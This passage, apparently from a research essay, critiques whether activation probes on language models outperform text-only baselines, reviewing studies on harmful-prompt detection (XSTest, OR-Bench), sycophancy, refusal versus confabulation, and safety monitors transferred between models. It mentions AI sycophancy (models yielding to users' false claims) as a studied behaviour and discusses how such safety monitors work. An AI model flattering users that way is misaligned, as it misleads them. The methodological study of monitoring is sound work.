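| Probed model | XSTest | Lead over text | OR-Bench | Lead over text | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
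| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

The lead nearly disappeared for Llama but stayed the same for the largest Qwen model. The probes flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions, so their many false alarms on OR-Bench suggest that they respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. Thresholds also transferred poorly, since one that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

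XSTest is especially hard for a word counter when whole groups are held out, because the counter has learned nothing about the words that decide the held-out questions. A probe can do better because language models give related words similar vectors. A sentence encoder has the same advantage, but Tsatsos did not test one.

On other tasks, classifiers based on word counts come much closer to matching probes. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied whether a model gives in when a user rejects its answer and insists on either a false claim or an opinion. The probes used the activation at the end of the conversation, while a TF-IDF classifier used the text of the model's last reply. For Gemma-3-12B, the probes scored 0.98 on facts and 0.93 on opinions, compared with 0.97 and 0.91 for TF-IDF. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes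 scored 0.91 and 0.92, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for TF-IDF.

Each test split contained about 100 conversations, so an AUROC near 0.92 has a standard error of roughly 0.03 on any one split. Averaging the scores over five splits reduces this error, but leads of 0.01 to 0.03 are still weak evidence. The lead of 0.08 is more convincing. The model computes the activations from the conversation's text, so Baez and colleagues' conclusion that the activations capture at least some structure "not recoverable from text alone" can't be literally true.

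The baseline also had less text than the probe. The probe's activation could carry information from the user's claim and the model's first answer, whereas TF-IDF had only the last reply. Similarly, when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a probe applied after the reasoning can draw on all of it, so a baseline given only the user's prompt may do worse only because it has less text. A fair baseline should get all the text the model has processed by the point where the probe is applied.

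Word counts might explain another of the paper's results. A probe trained on factual conversations scored 0.91 on opinion conversations in Gemma but only 0.61 in Llama, and Baez and colleagues infer that Gemma represents factual and opinion sycophancy similarly. But in the paper's examples, Gemma's replies use nearly the same stock phrases for both kinds. Its sycophantic replies tell users they are right to object, and its non-sycophantic replies use "I understand you disagree". Baez and colleagues also found that adding the direction for either kind to Gemma's activations affected both behaviours, but a direction that produced these phrases would also affect both. Training a TF-IDF baseline on one kind and testing it on the other would show how well the phrases alone transfer.

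A baseline that is weak in one language can be strong in another. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, trained classifiers to tell yes-no questions from questions such as "who" or "when". The probes used Glot500-m, a multilingual encoder, and the TF-IDF classifiers used the same tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent for the better of two TF-IDF classifiers and for the best probe:

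| Language | How it marks yes-no questions | TF-IDF | Probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | particle | 97.4 | 85.7 | −11.7 |
| English | word order | 83.6 | 97.3 | 13.7 |
| Finnish | suffix | 87.2 | 94.5 | 7.3 |
| Indonesian | mostly context | 67.3 | 80.9 | 13.6 |
| Japanese | mostly context | 64.1 | 82.6 | 18.5 |
| Korean | mostly context | 73.6 | 76.4 | 2.8 |
| Russian | particle | 86.4 | 97.3 | 10.9 |

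In Arabic, a single particle is often enough to determine the answer, and a word counter can easily detect it. The probe's input averages the vectors of all the tokens, which may dilute that one word. Explicit marking can't be the whole explanation, though, because the probe clearly outperforms word counts in Finnish and Russian. Its lead in Korean is three or four questions, and choosing the best of 12 layers in each language probably inflates the probes' scores. The Arabic result shows that a probe that beats word counts in English may not beat them in the target language of a translation test.

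### Input embeddings and untrained models

A probe that beats word counts may still depend on vocabulary, so averaged input embeddings are a useful control. In Laubrock's study of human and AI writing, the model's layers did not make authorship easier to detect in short German chat messages. Converting the published sensitivities to AUROCs gives 0.89 for counts of words and word pairs, 0.85 for averaged input embeddings and a median of 0.83 for the probes.

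The models also failed to use this information when Laubrock asked them who had written a message. The post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B leaned more towards "AI" for human messages than for AI ones, with an AUROC of about 0.28. Probes trained on newspaper articles also tended to reverse the labels when Laubrock applied them to the chats, with a typical AUROC of about 0.37 in the Gemma models, so traits that mark AI writing in one collection can mark human writing in another.

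In an informal, exploratory LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace tested the other internal control, an untrained model. They followed harm directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, using its developers' published checkpoints. They computed a direction for each of seven kinds of harm by subtracting the average activation for harmless Alpaca prompts from the average for harmful prompts. The directions had AUROCs of about 0.9 or higher even near initialisation, before the model had learned anything useful.

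Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts with different vocabulary. At the earliest checkpoints, the AUROC fell from 0.9 to between about 0.6 and 0.8, which keeps 25% to 75% of the original margin above chance (0.5). A probe on a network with almost no training can therefore partly pass a paraphrase test. This may be because the rewording kept much of the sentence structure, and other differences between the two datasets may also have helped.

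By the end of training, the AUROC on the reworded prompts was high again. The rise from the early checkpoints is better evidence than the final score alone that training contributed something. But the rise doesn't distinguish the probe from an outside encoder, because the encoder would also have learned to recognise rewordings during its own training.

### Does beating word counts reveal model-internal information?

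Kazei proposes that a probe is evidence of model-internal information only to the extent that it beats the best classifier built on features of the prompt by more than the variation between data splits. The baseline classifiers used TF-IDF, simple text statistics, and labels for a question's subject area and expected difficulty.

Kazei applied the rule to small models that either refused a factual question or confabulated, meaning they confidently gave a wrong answer. Before the model wrote anything, probes predicted which it would do. Their accuracy exceeded the best baseline's by 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, 7.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama difference was within the variation between splits.

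The rule guards well against overclaiming, but outperforming these baselines isn't enough to show that a probe reads information internal to the model. Another Qwen probe predicted whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. It was 98.2% accurate, 3 points better than the text features, which could rely mostly on the year in the question. Whether a question is about 2025 is a fact about the question, so a better text classifier could probably close the gap. Kazei sensibly treats this result as a check on the dataset and not as evidence about the model's internals.

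A probe can also detect an internal state without beating the text-only baseline. Suppose a model refuses every question that mentions 2025 and answers all the others. A classifier that looks for "2025" would predict the refusals perfectly, so no probe could do better. The model would still need some internal state that leads it to refuse. Llama 3.2 3B was close to this case. It refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly, so its probe had little room to improve on the baseline.

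Kazei's interventions are more informative than the size of the lead. Adding the Qwen probe's direction to the activation just before the reply made nearly all the wrong answers open with typical refusal wording, such as "As of", but only 30% became real refusals, because the model often went on to answer anyway. Pushing in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers. Making the model start with refusal wording, without changing the activations, also turned about a third of the wrong answers into refusals. The probe therefore seems to detect which opening words the model is about to write. A 7.4-point lead over TF-IDF could not have established this fact about the model's own processing.

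Kazei also trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity, the probe beat the hand-built baseline by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei acknowledges that this baseline probably underestimates what a text classifier could do. Ashuach and colleagues used a stronger baseline, activations from other language models, and found that a model's own activations had little or no overall advantage. A similar baseline might remove much of the probe's 24.9-point lead on Llama.

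### Probes against sentence encoders

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares a sentence encoder with probes trained on four chat models. Each probe predicts whether a request to an AI assistant needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, for example by making a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three parts are right.

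They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the assistant must check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |
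| Words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence embedding | 84.1 | 37.3 |

The probes beat the encoder by 8 to 11 points on ordinary requests and by 21 to 25 points on misleading ones. Choo and colleagues trained all the classifiers on the same 1,600 requests, so the probes' lead doesn't come from extra labels. Their lead is good evidence that these distinctions were easier to learn from the activations than from the tested embedding.

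That embedding was a weak baseline. E5-large-v2 is an English encoder with about 335 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of any probed model. It did no better than the word-count baselines, so it may be poorly suited to the task. The probes on all four models scored within a few points of one another, so whatever they detected seems to be common to chat models of this size, and a larger encoder might represent it equally well.

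A clinical study shows how much the choice of encoder can matter. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used discharge summaries to predict whether cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. The test set had 5,666 records covering 11 types of cancer. A probe on Qwen3-8B had a mean AUROC of 0.868. The main baseline was a logistic regression on vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an encoder of the same size from the same developer.

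The probe led the Qwen encoder by 0.006 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.015) and TF-IDF by 0.025 (0.015 to 0.035). Zhan and colleagues also trained a classifier on vectors from an older, much smaller English encoder made by Jina. The Qwen encoder beat the Jina encoder by 0.038, so the probe led the Jina encoder by roughly 0.04. A paper that tested only the Jina encoder could have reported a clear win for the activations on the same data.

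The near-tie is more striking because the probe was trained on 8,126 records across all the cancers, while each encoder-based classifier was trained on the 264 to 1,733 records for one cancer. Separate probes for each cancer had been unstable in the smaller groups. The encoder may also have had an advantage, because it seems to have received more of the longer summaries than the language model, which received shortened versions. A cleaner comparison would use the same text and records for both.

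Even when linear classifiers perform almost equally, a more expressive classifier might still extract more information. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested probes that can multiply two weighted sums of the activation, like the product *ab* in the earlier example about negated statements. On a task that depends on agreement between tokens, these probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 AUROC points across several sizes of the Pythia model. A researcher who uses such products in a probe should also allow them in the encoder-based classifier.

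### Prompted and fine-tuned models

Choo and colleagues also asked each probed model to make the three judgments itself, after showing it four examples. The models got all three right for 54% to 69% of ordinary requests, far less often than their probes did. Choo and colleagues call this pattern "structured but silent", meaning the activations contain information the model does not reliably express.

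The word counters make that interpretation less convincing. A classifier on words and word pairs got 83% right, which also beat the models' own answers, but it used only the text and so could not have uncovered knowledge the models were failing to express. Both the probes and the word counters had learned the labelling rules from 1,600 examples, while the prompted models were given only four. One rather artificial rule classifies a request by its explicit verbs, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user plans to book one. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or training might elicit better answers.

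In the clinical study, the prompted model was a much stronger baseline. Zhan and colleagues scored each patient by the probability the model gave to the answer indicating death. With no labelled examples, the model had a mean AUROC of 0.858, only 0.010 below the probe's. An earlier wording of the prompt gave 0.828, which would have made the probe's lead four times as large. Adding five similar patients and their outcomes to the prompt made the ranking worse, apparently because the model gave too much weight to how many of them had died.

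*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compared its probes with medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task. The probes performed about as well while using roughly a millionth of the computation. The paper also suggests using probes as a first filter for a model that needs more computation, the two-stage arrangement described earlier. These results strongly support using probes, but matching a text-only model's performance is not evidence that the activations reveal something the text-only model would miss.

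### Probes that work on more than one model

A probe that also works on a different model is less likely to depend on something peculiar to the first. Tsatsos applied the probes trained on the four base models, which had not had chat training, to two later versions of each model without changing the probes. One version was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on another model's written reasoning.

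The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. If the rotation were the only change and both classes formed round clouds of equal size, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores.

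Chat training changes how a model responds to harmful requests, so a probe that tracked the model's decision to refuse might have scored differently afterwards. The stable scores fit better with a probe that tracks some property of the request. But Tsatsos didn't measure refusals, and the later versions inherited much of their processing from the base model.

Lee and Kondor prove a related result for models with no common ancestor. If two models produce identical output scores for every input, then under some technical conditions the final-layer activations of one are a linear transformation of the other's. Every linear probe on the final layer of one model therefore has an equivalent on the other. For example, if model B's activations are twice model A's and B's output weights are half as large, the two models' outputs are the same, and halving the weights of a probe trained on A gives a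 probe for B with the same scores.

Real models never match this closely, but Lee and Kondor also transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples for Mistral. If a monitor works on models from two developers, it probably relies on content that both models extract from the text. A good encoder separate from both models may well extract that content too.

### The comparison that is still missing

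None of these comparisons used translated harmful prompts. Choo and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues included sentence encoders but worked in English. Aziz and colleagues translated harmful prompts, as did Balani and Panda, but neither team trained a classifier on sentence embeddings of them. These results therefore don't show how a harmfulness probe would compare with a classifier on multilingual embeddings in Swahili or Amharic.

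Existing results suggest that the difference between a probe and a text-only baseline will vary. For easy negatives in French or Spanish, I expect little difference between a probe and a strong encoder, because both should score close to 1.0.

Hard negatives leave more room for a gap between the probe and the text-only baseline, as the misleading requests did in Choo and colleagues' study. In Amharic, either the probe or the baseline could score higher, since the baseline's encoder and the probed model may both represent the language poorly.

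The experiment would take little compute because Balani and Panda's hard condition has 450 prompts in ten languages, which gives an encoder such as Qwen3-Embedding-8B only 4,500 short texts to process. A logistic regression trained on the English vectors could then be tested on the same translations as the probe.
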